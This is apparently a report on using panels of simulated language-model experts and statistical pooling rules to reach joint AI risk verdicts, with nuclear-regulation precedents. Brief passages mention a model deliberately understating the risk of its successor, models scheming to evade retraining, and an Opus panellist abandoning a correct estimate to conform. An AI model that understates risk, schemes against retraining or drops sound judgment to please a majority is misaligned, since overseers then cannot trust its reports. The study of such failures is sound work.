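The most useful result in *Scalable Delphi* came from a disagreement between the human experts and the simulated panels. For one question in the larger study, they had to estimate the average ransom paid across all successful attacks. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five panellists in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

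The literal wording of the question seems to fit the models' reading, since most successful attacks bring in no ransom. Lorenz and Fritz treat the human reading as the intended one. When they reworded the question to ask for the average among victims who pay and reran it, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

GPT-5.1's written rationales showed the calculation, but for Opus 4.1 the researchers found it only in the reasoning trace, the text that the model produces before its answer. A facilitator who reads only the rationales may not notice a misreading.

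The Opus panel's estimates got worse in the second round, so a facilitator who saw only the final ones would have found less sign of the intended reading than in the first round. One panellist started at $575,000, but after the mediator mentioned in the summary that one expert was notably higher, it called itself an outlier and dropped to $275,000. The GPT panellist with the same persona kept its figure and suggested that the others had mixed ransom size with the chance of payment.

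### An earlier pipeline for safety cases

Barrett and colleagues used a simulated Delphi to judge doubts about a safety case. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The Delphi ended when the standard deviation of the copies' probability estimates fell below 10 points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers had changed less, whether they were knowledgeable or just stubborn.

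To test the pipeline, Barrett and colleagues asked it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had been posted after the model's training data ended and had since been settled. The pipeline was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use news from after the training data ended. But its probabilities were less extreme, and calibration alone can't show that a forecaster is informative. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't.

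The researchers then applied the pipeline to eight doubts about a template safety case. It gave 67% to the doubt that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, and 19% to the doubt that models scheme to get around retraining. The other six fell between 62% and 73%. Over ten runs, each figure varied by only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human experts. Reproducible figures make an assessment easier to audit, but a model's systematic errors will recur in every run. Success on news questions also does not show that the pipeline can judge how executives would behave in an emergency.

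### Fifty personas, or one panellist?

Personas are meant to give a panel of language models the variety that a human panel gets from different careers. In the repeat of SaferAI's larger study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 points per question in the first round, and by 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same persona on GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the pilot with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates changed by 3 points or less.

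Similar estimates don't prove that panellists make the same errors, but other tests have measured the errors directly. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) covers three personas of one model that checked whether evidence supported a claim. The correlations between their errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86, averaging 0.67. By the variance formula for panels, three such panellists are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and fifty would be equivalent to about 1.5. GPT-4o-mini's personas might do better or worse on safety-case questions, but the size of a 50-persona panel is little reason to trust its judgment.

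Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. On the main dataset, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel. Human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three datasets, but the comparison may favour them because the right answer was defined as the majority answer of 100 annotators.

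Newer and more accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a dataset about safe and unsafe responses, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of its majority vote on that dataset from 67% to 71%, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

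Whether two models come from different companies is an unreliable guide to how much their errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports error correlations on product labels of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between within-family and cross-family correlations for leading models, and in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), switching to an auditor from another family did not reduce the number of shared errors. A facilitator would have to measure the correlation on practice questions, as with human panellists. All these tests used questions with right and wrong answers, so the correlations for probability estimates may differ.

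### Giving way to the majority

Language models often abandon their own answer when others disagree, as the Opus panellist did with its reading of the ransom question. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill in a missing word 100 times. Each model then chose between two words after reading that other participants, who were invented, had all picked the one it favoured less. When the model sometimes used that word itself, a single participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. When the word gave the sentence a very different meaning, the participants had no effect.

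Several words can fit a blank, so a model that switches between them isn't necessarily making a mistake. But these models moved most towards plausible answers, and a panel's median is usually a plausible number. Feedback that is slightly wrong would therefore do more damage than absurd feedback.

Numbers in the briefing can have a similar effect. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B ignored an irrelevant anchor when it knew the answer. When asked about invented quantities, it practically repeated the anchor. That may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information, but overseers mostly need panels for quantities that nobody knows.

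Language models seem to give in to a majority less often when they reason before answering and can see their own earlier answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models were shown a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. They adopted it 13.3% of the time when they answered at once and 6.7% when they reasoned first. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) found that a small model gave in to a majority on 89% of questions when its own earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible, so a facilitator should remind each simulated panellist of its previous estimate. Ni also found that the internal activity of some models that had switched still represented the fact behind their original answer, so their stated agreement overstated how far the majority had replaced their own reasoning.

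Whether feedback makes simulated panels more accurate depends on how the panellists differ. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's reasons and forecast again. Groups of three different models with the same information improved by about 4%, while groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The gain is small and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the study's four comparisons.

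Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, improved the forecasts of three copies of one model by splitting the evidence among them. All three saw the same half of the documents, and each received a private share of the rest. After they exchanged reasons, their forecasts had 12–18% lower squared error than those of the best rival methods. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when all three saw everything. Schneider and Schramm also divided information and found no such benefit, but in their experiment the extra information hadn't improved even the first forecasts, so there was little of use to share. Splitting the evidence is easy with simulated panellists, but a human overseer would object to receiving less than her colleagues.

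### A model judging its maker's product

If a panel of overseers uses GPT models to estimate the risk from OpenAI's next release, OpenAI controls those panellists, can change them between rounds and has a stake in the answer. The panellists and the new model could also share blind spots from their training. More worryingly, a model might deliberately understate the risk from its successor, a type of behaviour that Apollo Research is investigating at OpenAI. None of the experiments with simulated panels tested for these problems.

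Hiding the name of the model under review could keep a panellist from favouring its own maker, but in the benchmark tests the estimates lost most of their accuracy without names. The facilitator could instead describe the new model's abilities in detail and attribute it to different companies in different runs. If the estimated risk falls when the panellist's own maker is named, she has found a bias.

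Excluding the developer's models from the panel is simpler and removes the conflict of interest, but it leaves the errors that models from different companies share. If the panel uses models with published weights, overseers can also run them on their own computers without sending one developer's confidential test results to another.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of model panellists is checking the wording of questions. In the ransom case, one GPT-5.1 panellist's first-round estimate for the least capable system was about $560,000, while the other four gave $171,000 to $180,000. A facilitator who had tried the draft question on the models would have seen that split and could have reworded the question before any human answered it. She should use several models and read their reasoning traces where she can. We can't tell from one documented case how many ambiguities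 this check would catch, and it may miss those that confuse people but not models.

Simulated panellists can also help the facilitator rehearse. She can use their realistic estimates and rationales to test her charts and summaries and to time each stage. For a rehearsal, the answers only need to be plausible, so the panellists' shared errors don't matter.

Rerunning a panel of language models when evidence changes is promising but calls for more caution. Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 a few years of ice-sheet observations that the 2019 experts had not seen, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the medians fell by the right amount, and a few years of data might deserve less weight in a forecast for 2300. If a new test result changed the model's estimates a lot, overseers would have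 a reason to reconvene the human panel. The facilitator should also run the model several times on the old evidence, so that she doesn't mistake ordinary variation between runs for the effect of the new result.

Simulated panels are attractive for filling in a large risk model, because human experts tire after a hundred estimates. The benchmark results give some support for using them to estimate success rates close to those already measured, but none for estimating numbers of attackers or for systems beyond the tested range, where the two models disagreed most. The spread of a simulated panel's final estimates is also a poor measure of uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between different underlying models better signals.

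This evidence does not justify giving simulated panellists a vote in a joint safety judgment, or treating their agreement with a human panel as confirmation. If overseers run a simulated panel alongside their own, the facilitator should withhold its estimates from the human panellists until they have submitted their first round, because those estimates would anchor them as any others would.

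## Combining the final estimates into one number

After the last private round, the facilitator has several estimates of the same quantity, and a government will probably want a single number. Suppose five overseers put the probability that Model X crosses a certain threshold at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Depending on the formula, the combined figure could range from 7.6% to 21%.

### Mean, median and odds

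The mean of the five estimates is 105 / 5 = 21%, and the median is 10%.

Another formula uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The facilitator multiplies the odds *o*₁ to *o*ₙ of the *n* panellists, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

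*p* = *o* / (1 + *o*)

The five odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.000244, and the fifth root of that, 0.189, is their geometric mean. This converts to a probability of 0.189 / 1.189 = 15.9%. The method depends on ratios of odds, so lowering an estimate from 10% to 5% reduces the result about as much as lowering one from 60% to 42%.

Extremising moves the pooled estimate further from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, odds of 0.189 (15.9%) become 0.082 (7.6%). The same exponent would raise a pooled estimate of 70% to 78%.

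Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when such formulas are exactly right for two sources. The mean is right when the estimates describe alternative cases and nobody knows which case applies. For example, one overseer's figure may assume that customers can switch off Model X's safeguards, and another's that they can't. If both assumptions are equally likely, the mean of the two figures is the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds is right when both sources repeat the same evidence.

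Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two estimates, the mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. A safety panel's cut-off will usually be far below 50%, so the two formulas can easily put the same model on different sides of the cut-off.

### When extremising helps

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely, to explain the case for extremising. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, which should raise their probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads, and the right forecast is 3/4. The mean and the geometric mean of odds give 2/3 in both cases. Raising the combined odds to the power of about 1.6 would give the right answer for different flips and the wrong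 one for the same flip.

Extremising makes sense when two overseers have each run their own tests, because their evidence is separate. If they both read the same results in the evidence pack, extremising would count those results twice. Discussion also turns separate evidence into shared evidence. Once an overseer has explained her private test, the others' second estimates already take it into account, so extremising suits first-round estimates better than final ones.

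Extremising has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows, within a mathematical model of forecasters with different information, that slightly extremising a pooled forecast is more likely to help than to harm it. Overconfidence is one reason for caution. Tammet and colleagues show that if two sources with independent evidence both report log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) twice as large as they should be, the plain geometric mean of their odds is already right.

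Rare harms cause a further problem, because the usual formula pushes away from 50%. That makes sense only if the panellists would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. For independent evidence and a shared starting probability, the formula that Tammet and colleagues give for two sources extends to any number:

combined odds = starting odds × (*o*₁ / starting odds) × … × (*o*ₙ / starting odds)

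This gives about 0.02% if all five overseers started at 50%, and 62% if they started at 10%. An overseer who moved from 50% to 10% has found strong evidence that the model won't cross the threshold, but one who started at 10% and still says 10% has learned nothing. In the second case, only the fifth overseer made a large update, and it was towards the model crossing the threshold. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns that simply adding up log-odds counts the starting probability twice.

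The same applies to milder extremising. With an exponent of 1.5, pushing the odds away from a starting probability of 10% raises a pooled estimate of 15.9% to 19.8%, whereas pushing them away from 50% lowers it to 7.6%. A panel that shares an evidence pack and has no agreed starting probability should therefore not extremise.

### When one overseer overstates

Suppose the fifth overseer's true estimate is 60%, but after seeing in the feedback that everyone else's is much lower, they report 95% in the last round to pull the result up. The table shows the effect of this answer and of two more extreme ones.

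| Fifth overseer says | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Extremised, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 10% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| 95% | 28% | 10% | 23.9% | 15.0% |
| 99.99% | 29% | 10% | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 10% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

With five panellists, one person can move the mean by only a fifth of the change in her own answer, so given the other four estimates, the fifth overseer cannot push it above 29%. By contrast, one panellist can move the geometric mean of odds most of the way to 0% or 100%, and an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% determines the result regardless of the other estimates. The facilitator could limit estimates to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%, but an honest estimate for a very unlikely catastrophe may be below 0.1%.

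The last row matters as much as the others because an overseer that relies on a developer for access has a reason to understate the risk, and under the odds formula one tiny estimate can nearly cancel out four larger ones.

The fifth overseer gains nothing by exaggerating, because anyone whose estimate is already above the median can only lower it by misreporting. An overseer at or below the median can raise it by reporting a number above it, but only as far as the next highest estimate. If one of the overseers who said 10% said 90% instead, the median would rise to 20%.

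This resistance is a drawback when the fifth overseer knows something the others don't, as the auditor did about the unmonitored cloud customers. If the others have examined her evidence and still say 10%, it is reasonable for her figure to have little effect. But if a confidentiality agreement stopped her from explaining her figure, the median leaves out the best information on the panel. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates and averaging the rest has the same drawback, since it gives 13.3% whether she says 60% or 95%.

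For a probability, the plain mean seems the better choice for a small panel of overseers. It limits how far any one of them can move the result by exaggerating, but a lone warning still counts, since 12 of the 21 points come from the fifth overseer. However, a single alarmist can make a fairly safe model look risky. Publishing the median too, along with the highest estimate and its rationale, would let readers see when this may have happened. For amounts of money or numbers of attackers, the median is still safer because one enormous figure can distort the mean.

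The record can also help the facilitator detect overstatement. If an overseer said 60% in the first round and 95% in the last, and her final rationale contains nothing new, the facilitator can ask her why her estimate rose. This check would miss an overseer who exaggerated from the first round.

### Weights from questions with known answers

All these formulas weight every overseer equally. The Classical Model, the mathematician Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts, gives more weight to those who do better on practice questions. Panellists answer 10 to 15 such questions, giving a low, middle and high figure for each. They choose the low and high figures so that they see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

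If a panellist is well calibrated, the true answers should fall below her low figure 5% of the time, between low and middle 45%, between middle and high 45%, and above high 5%. Write *p*₁ to *p*₄ for these expected shares and *s*₁ to *s*₄ for the shares observed over *N* questions. The facilitator calculates

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

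and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a score called statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. If ten answers split 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four intervals, the score is 0.83. If they split 2, 3, 3, 2, it is about 0.10.

Anyone could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the method also measures information, meaning how concentrated a panellist's estimates are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Each panellist's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy times their information, or zero if their accuracy is below a cut-off. In the example, the weighted mean is 36% if the fifth overseer gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, and 11% if she gets none.

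### Do the weights help?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies that clients such as the British government had commissioned from 2006 onwards, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them, but this was an easy test because it used the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke then set the weights using about 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

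Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. On the held-out questions, performance weights were somewhat less statistically accurate on average (0.43 against 0.54) and won because their ranges were narrower. Cooke and his colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest, but an overseer who mainly fears a result worse than the panel's highest figure might not.

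Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage when they looked at 28 studies, but not when they looked at 40. These tests removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the answer to that question. Cooke objects that removing a question an expert answered badly increases that expert's weight for the test on that question. The objection is sound, but the best evidence for the method still comes from Cooke and his co-authors.

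Much of the gain from performance weights also depends on having at least one very good expert. In the 49 studies, performance weights scored about 2.1 times as high as equal weights when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it was below. Such experts may be uncommon, since fewer than a third of those in the original 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts*.

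Performance weights add less if the panel needs only a single best figure. Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' medians typically had 1.65 times the error of performance-weighted estimates. It had 1.46 times the error of a method that weighted the experts equally but combined their full distributions and took the median of the result. Compared with that equal-weight method, performance weighting reduced the error by a factor of only about 1.13.

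In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested performance weights on data from the Great Barrier Reef study. The weights gave narrower ranges than equally weighted distributions and were about equally well calibrated. With some versions of the weights, a few groups' best estimates were worse than the typical individual's. The test also favoured the weights, because it used the same questions to set and to judge them. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to.

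The scores are also fragile. The best participant scored 0.53 out of a possible 0.93 for statistical accuracy, and one answer out of 13 accounted for the difference. A panellist whose middle estimates were exactly right on nine of ten questions could fail the test, because all nine answers would count as falling on the same side of those estimates.

### Why scoring questions are hard to find for AI

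Hemming and colleagues struggled to find scoring questions about the reef, even though scientists monitor it closely, because few measurements would be available within three to six months. A panel of AI overseers could base its scoring questions on unpublished test results, but panelists who predict test results well may not be good at judging the risk of catastrophe.

Questions about real but rare harms don't solve this, because nearly all of them have the same answer. Suppose one overseer gives each of ten independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 5%. The chance that none of the ten happens is 90% if the first overseer is right and 60% if the second is, so seeing none of them happen would be only weak evidence for the first.

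Estimates of zero cause problems even in ordinary tests. A model with its safeguards on may complete an attack in none of 50 runs, and a panellist may reasonably give zero as both her low and middle figures. The Classical Model requires these figures to differ, so Hemming and colleagues replaced zeros with tiny numbers such as 0.00001. When they changed the answers to two questions to 0.000011, the typical group's statistical accuracy rose from about 0.36 to above 0.53 under most formulas, though the experts' knowledge of coral had not changed.

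Weights would also cause political difficulties, because a state institute that scored badly could have no influence on a verdict its government is supposed to accept. Equal weights are the better default for a panel of overseers, at least until there is a stock of good questions. If a panel collects practice answers, the facilitator can also calculate the weighted result and publish it for comparison.

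### Combining ranges

The simplest way to combine ranges is to average the low ends and average the high ends, as the IDEA guide recommends. Cooke and colleagues call this a severe mistake when the aim is to combine distributions. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks at all likely.

The alternative is to average probabilities. For any value, the facilitator works out the probability each panellist gives to the truth being below it, then averages these probabilities. The panel's 90% range runs from the value where this average reaches 5% to the value where it reaches 95%. For the two experts, this range is roughly 0 to 11.

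The seven IDEA panellists who estimated how many of 50 runs Model X would complete gave ranges that averaged 5 to 25. If these were all 90% ranges, the average suggests a 5% chance of more than 25 successes. But if Crane (18 to 42) and Swift (6 to 35) spread their probability evenly between their low, best and high figures, Crane would put that chance at about 69% and Swift at about 31%. Finch's high figure was 25, which implies 5%. Even if the other four panellists thought it impossible, the average of the seven probabilities would be 15%, not 5%.

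Ranges made by averaging the ends of experts' ranges failed the test of statistical accuracy in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. On the reef questions, 90% ranges made this way typically contained the truth 77% of the time, against 85% for averaged probabilities. But they were also much narrower, covering about 25% of the spread of all answers compared with 42%. Hemming treats the choice between the methods as a value judgement in her slides, *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. For a safety panel, a range that is too narrow is usually a worse error than one that is too wide.

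The panel shouldn't rely on ranges alone, because they give little help in choosing a best figure. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, studied how well any formula can turn ranges into one forecast when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. They judged each formula by its worst case, assuming that each extra expert adds no more than the one before. They found that with 80% ranges from two or more experts, no formula guarantees a better result than ignoring the experts and naming the middle of the scale.

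Middle estimates offer a slightly better worst-case guarantee, but only if the facilitator moves their average most of the way to the middle of the scale. For the seven panellists, that would raise the average from 13 runs out of 50 to about 23. Nobody should report 23, because the worst case is very unlikely to be the actual one. This is a good reason to ask for a best estimate as well as a range, as the four-step format does.

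### Fixing the rule before the first round

If the overseers choose a formula after seeing risk estimates of 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, anyone who wants the model released can make a technical case for the median, and anyone who wants to stop it can make one for the mean. Soares and colleagues count a method as structured elicitation only if its users prepare the protocol in advance, and the formula should be part of that protocol.

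The overseers can also agree on how to choose the formula. In Cooke's studies, experts or decision-makers usually agree beforehand to use whichever combination scores best on the practice questions. The Sheffield elicitation framework uses no formula. Experts give private estimates, discuss them, and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude. This lets the group weigh a lone dissenter's evidence on its merits, but the final number comes from the open negotiation that private estimates are meant to avoid.

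Besides the formula, the written rule should specify how to treat estimates of 0% and 100%, how to calculate the median for an even number of panellists, whether to count the estimates of panellists who leave, and how to combine ranges. If the panel extremises, the rule must give the exponent and the starting probability. The rule can still let the facilitator publish results from other formulas, provided everyone knows which figure is official.

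Announcing the formula lets panellists work out how far to exaggerate. Keeping it secret would protect only the first panel, since others could soon infer it from the published estimates and result.

The overseers should try the combining rule on invented estimates before anyone sees real ones, and should include a set with a single high figure. If they are unhappy with a median of 10% when one estimate is 60%, they can still change the rule without helping or harming any particular developer.

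## From the pooled estimate to a joint verdict

Suppose the official pooling rule is the mean, and five overseers' estimates of the probability that Model X has crossed the threshold average 21%. That figure alone isn't enough to decide whether the developer should release the model. One government could reasonably allow the release at 21% and another could reasonably block it at 5%, if they differ over how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or block a safe one. The panellists know a lot about the model, but that gives them no special authority on how bad each mistake would be.

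Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Risk analysis estimates how likely and severe a harm is. In risk evaluation, someone then uses criteria from the planning stage to decide whether to accept the risk. Anterola and colleagues likewise say that their expected-harm calculation "does not determine release decisions".

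### Deriving a cut-off

Let *C* be the cost of holding the release and *L* the loss if the developer releases a model that has crossed the threshold. Assume for now that holding prevents the whole loss. If the panel's probability is *p*, releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while holding it costs *C* either way. The government should therefore hold the release if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

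If the loss would be eight times the cost of holding, the cut-off is 1/8, or 12.5%. The table applies this cut-off to the four figures that different formulas produced from the same five estimates (5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%).

| Formula | Pooled estimate | Expected loss from release, if holding costs 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21% | 1.68 | Hold |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.9% | 1.27 | Hold |
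| Median | 10% | 0.80 | Release |
| Extremised odds | 7.6% | 0.61 | Release |

Here the choice of formula changes the verdict only when the loss is between about 5 and 13 times the cost of holding. Below that range all four formulas lead to release, and above it all four lead to holding.

The calculation also supports using the mean if a government thinks each of the five overseers is equally likely to be right. Its expected loss is then the average of 5% of *L*, 10% of *L* and so on, which is 21% of *L*. This argument is weaker if the overseers have separate evidence.

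A government that allows a release at 21% is acting as if the loss from a catastrophe were less than about five times the cost of holding. This is true even if it has not done the sum or, like many people, thinks nobody can put a price on a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, observe that people often balance cost against confidence informally, if they state the balance at all. If the government states its ratio, others can argue with it.

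Governments will often choose different ratios. A delay mainly hurts the developer and its customers, while the victims of an attack could live anywhere, so the developer's home government will probably set a higher cut-off than a country that has no large AI company. With cut-offs of 25% and 12.5%, two governments could accept the same estimate of 21% and reach opposite verdicts.

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1, but a government that could not recover from the larger loss would want a lower cut-off. It also assumes that holding Model X prevents the whole loss, but holding it might prevent only half if criminals can use a rival model instead. The cut-off then doubles to 25%, and all four formulas favour release.

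### Options between release and a hold

Overseers can also recommend a limited release. Suppose that selling Model X only to vetted customers costs 0.4 times as much as holding it and leaves a tenth of the potential loss.

| Option | Cost if the model has not crossed the threshold | Cost if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 8 |
| Release to vetted customers | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 |

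The limited release has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 5.6% and 75%. All four pooled estimates are in that range, so the overseers would reach the same verdict with any of the formulas. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a panel should also estimate how much risk would remain under each limited option.

The overseers could also choose a short pause for more testing. If a pause is a tenth as bad as a full hold, and the tests would show for certain whether the model has crossed the threshold, pausing is better than releasing whenever the probability that it has crossed is above about 1.4%.

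### Forms of joint verdict

Overseers could issue a joint verdict in at least four forms. The effects on candour described below are predictions based on the overseers' incentives, and I don't know of a trial with overseers of AI that has tested them.

| Form | Result for the five estimates, with a 12.5% cut-off |
|---|---|
| One number (the mean) | Hold, at 21% |
| A range with named disagreements | 5% to 60%, with no automatic verdict |
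| A hold if any one body objects | Hold |
| A majority with a published minority view | Release, by three to two |

A single pooled number is easy to understand, but if it is the mean, one overseer can decide the verdict. If the overseer who said 60% had said 10%, the mean would have been 11% and the verdict would have been to release the model. A single number also hides that three of the five gave 10% or less. It weakens accountability too, since every overseer can say that the formula made the decision.

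If the overseers report a range, they explain what they disagree about, such as the monitoring of cloud customers. Panellists have less reason to exaggerate when they aren't trying to sway a single figure, although the highest risk estimate will probably get the headlines. The government has to make the decision and defend it, and if it already wants the model on the market, it can quote the low end of the range.

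**A hold triggered by any one overseer** protects best against a danger that only one has noticed, but causes many false alarms. Suppose each of five overseers wrongly objects to 10% of the models that have not crossed the threshold and misses 30% of those that have. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Holds a model that has not crossed | Releases a model that has |
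|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five objects | 41% | 0.2% |
| At least three of the five object | 0.9% | 16% |

If one model in ten has crossed the threshold, the majority rule has the lower average loss when missing a crossing is eight times as bad as holding a model. The single-objection rule has the lower average loss once that ratio exceeds about 23. If the overseers' errors are correlated, the two rules give more similar results, and the single-objection rule protects less than the table suggests.

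A veto could also change what overseers report. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access knows that everyone will blame her for the delay, so she may say 12% when she believes 15%. An institute whose government wants to protect a rival company could stop the release with one exaggerated estimate.

**A majority vote** gives the same verdict as the median when the number of overseers is odd. It wastes information because it treats an estimate of 60% like one of 13%. Publishing the minority's reasons makes up for some of that loss. Dissenters can be blunt because they don't have to persuade anyone, and readers can check later who was right. In a small panel, however, the published reasons will probably reveal who dissented.

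I would have the panel publish the mean with the full range and the minority's reasons. I would also let any one overseer pause a release for about five days by presenting specific new evidence, but require the mean to exceed the cut-off for a longer hold. An overseer who had found something serious could then delay a release without having a full veto. She could still push the mean over the cut-off with a very high estimate, but the published range and reasons would show that the hold depended on her estimate.

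### The nuclear and food-safety precedents

American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with earthquakes. Two large studies in the 1980s used expert judgment to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, but their average results differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored a committee to design a better procedure. The committee's guidelines came out in 1997, and the version described here is the NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

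A team of experts gathers the relevant data and competing models, and questions the people who advocate them. It then builds a weighted set of models to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the spread around it and its outer limits. The experts don't have to choose a single correct model. They leave out views they consider indefensible, with an explanation, because NRC warns that giving such views a token weight may produce unforeseen results.

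AI overseers should be cautious about copying that last rule. In the eight-week study of people who disagreed about AI, either side might have called the other's view indefensible. An AI panel would do better to keep every estimate and correct only misreadings, with the panellist's agreement.

No test can prove that the team has captured the full range, so NRC relies on the procedure and on reviewers who follow the project from the start. The reviewers serve as individuals and do not represent their employers. They don't have to agree with the team's earthquake models, but they must reach a consensus on whether the team followed the procedure and justified its judgments, and they state their conclusion in a closure letter. The regulator can then accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. Overseers of AI might find it easier to sign a joint statement on whether an assessment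 was sound than to sign a joint probability.

Other parts of the procedure would also suit an AI panel. The company that needs the licence pays for the study but may not interfere with it, and an AI developer could fund a panel on the same terms. An expert may argue for her own model at an agreed point in the project, then go back to judging all the models impartially. An overseer who designed a disputed test could do the same.

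NRC also worries that experts will steer their estimates towards a known limit, so it suggests showing early results only relative to a base case, which hides the actual level of shaking. AI panellists could likewise give their estimates without knowing the cut-off. Officials outside the panel would set it before the first round, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and reveal it after the last round. They couldn't change the cut-off to suit the result, and panellists couldn't aim just above or below it. Developers may complain about a hidden standard, and after several panels people will be able to guess roughly where it lies.

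Regulators have used this procedure on a large scale. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked the operators of every American nuclear power plant for information, and they reassessed their earthquake hazards with the second most demanding version of the procedure. That version requires three workshops, and the NRC also suggests at least four working meetings. This is far too much for a two-week panel. The simplest version needs only a small team and at least two reviewers, who must still join early.

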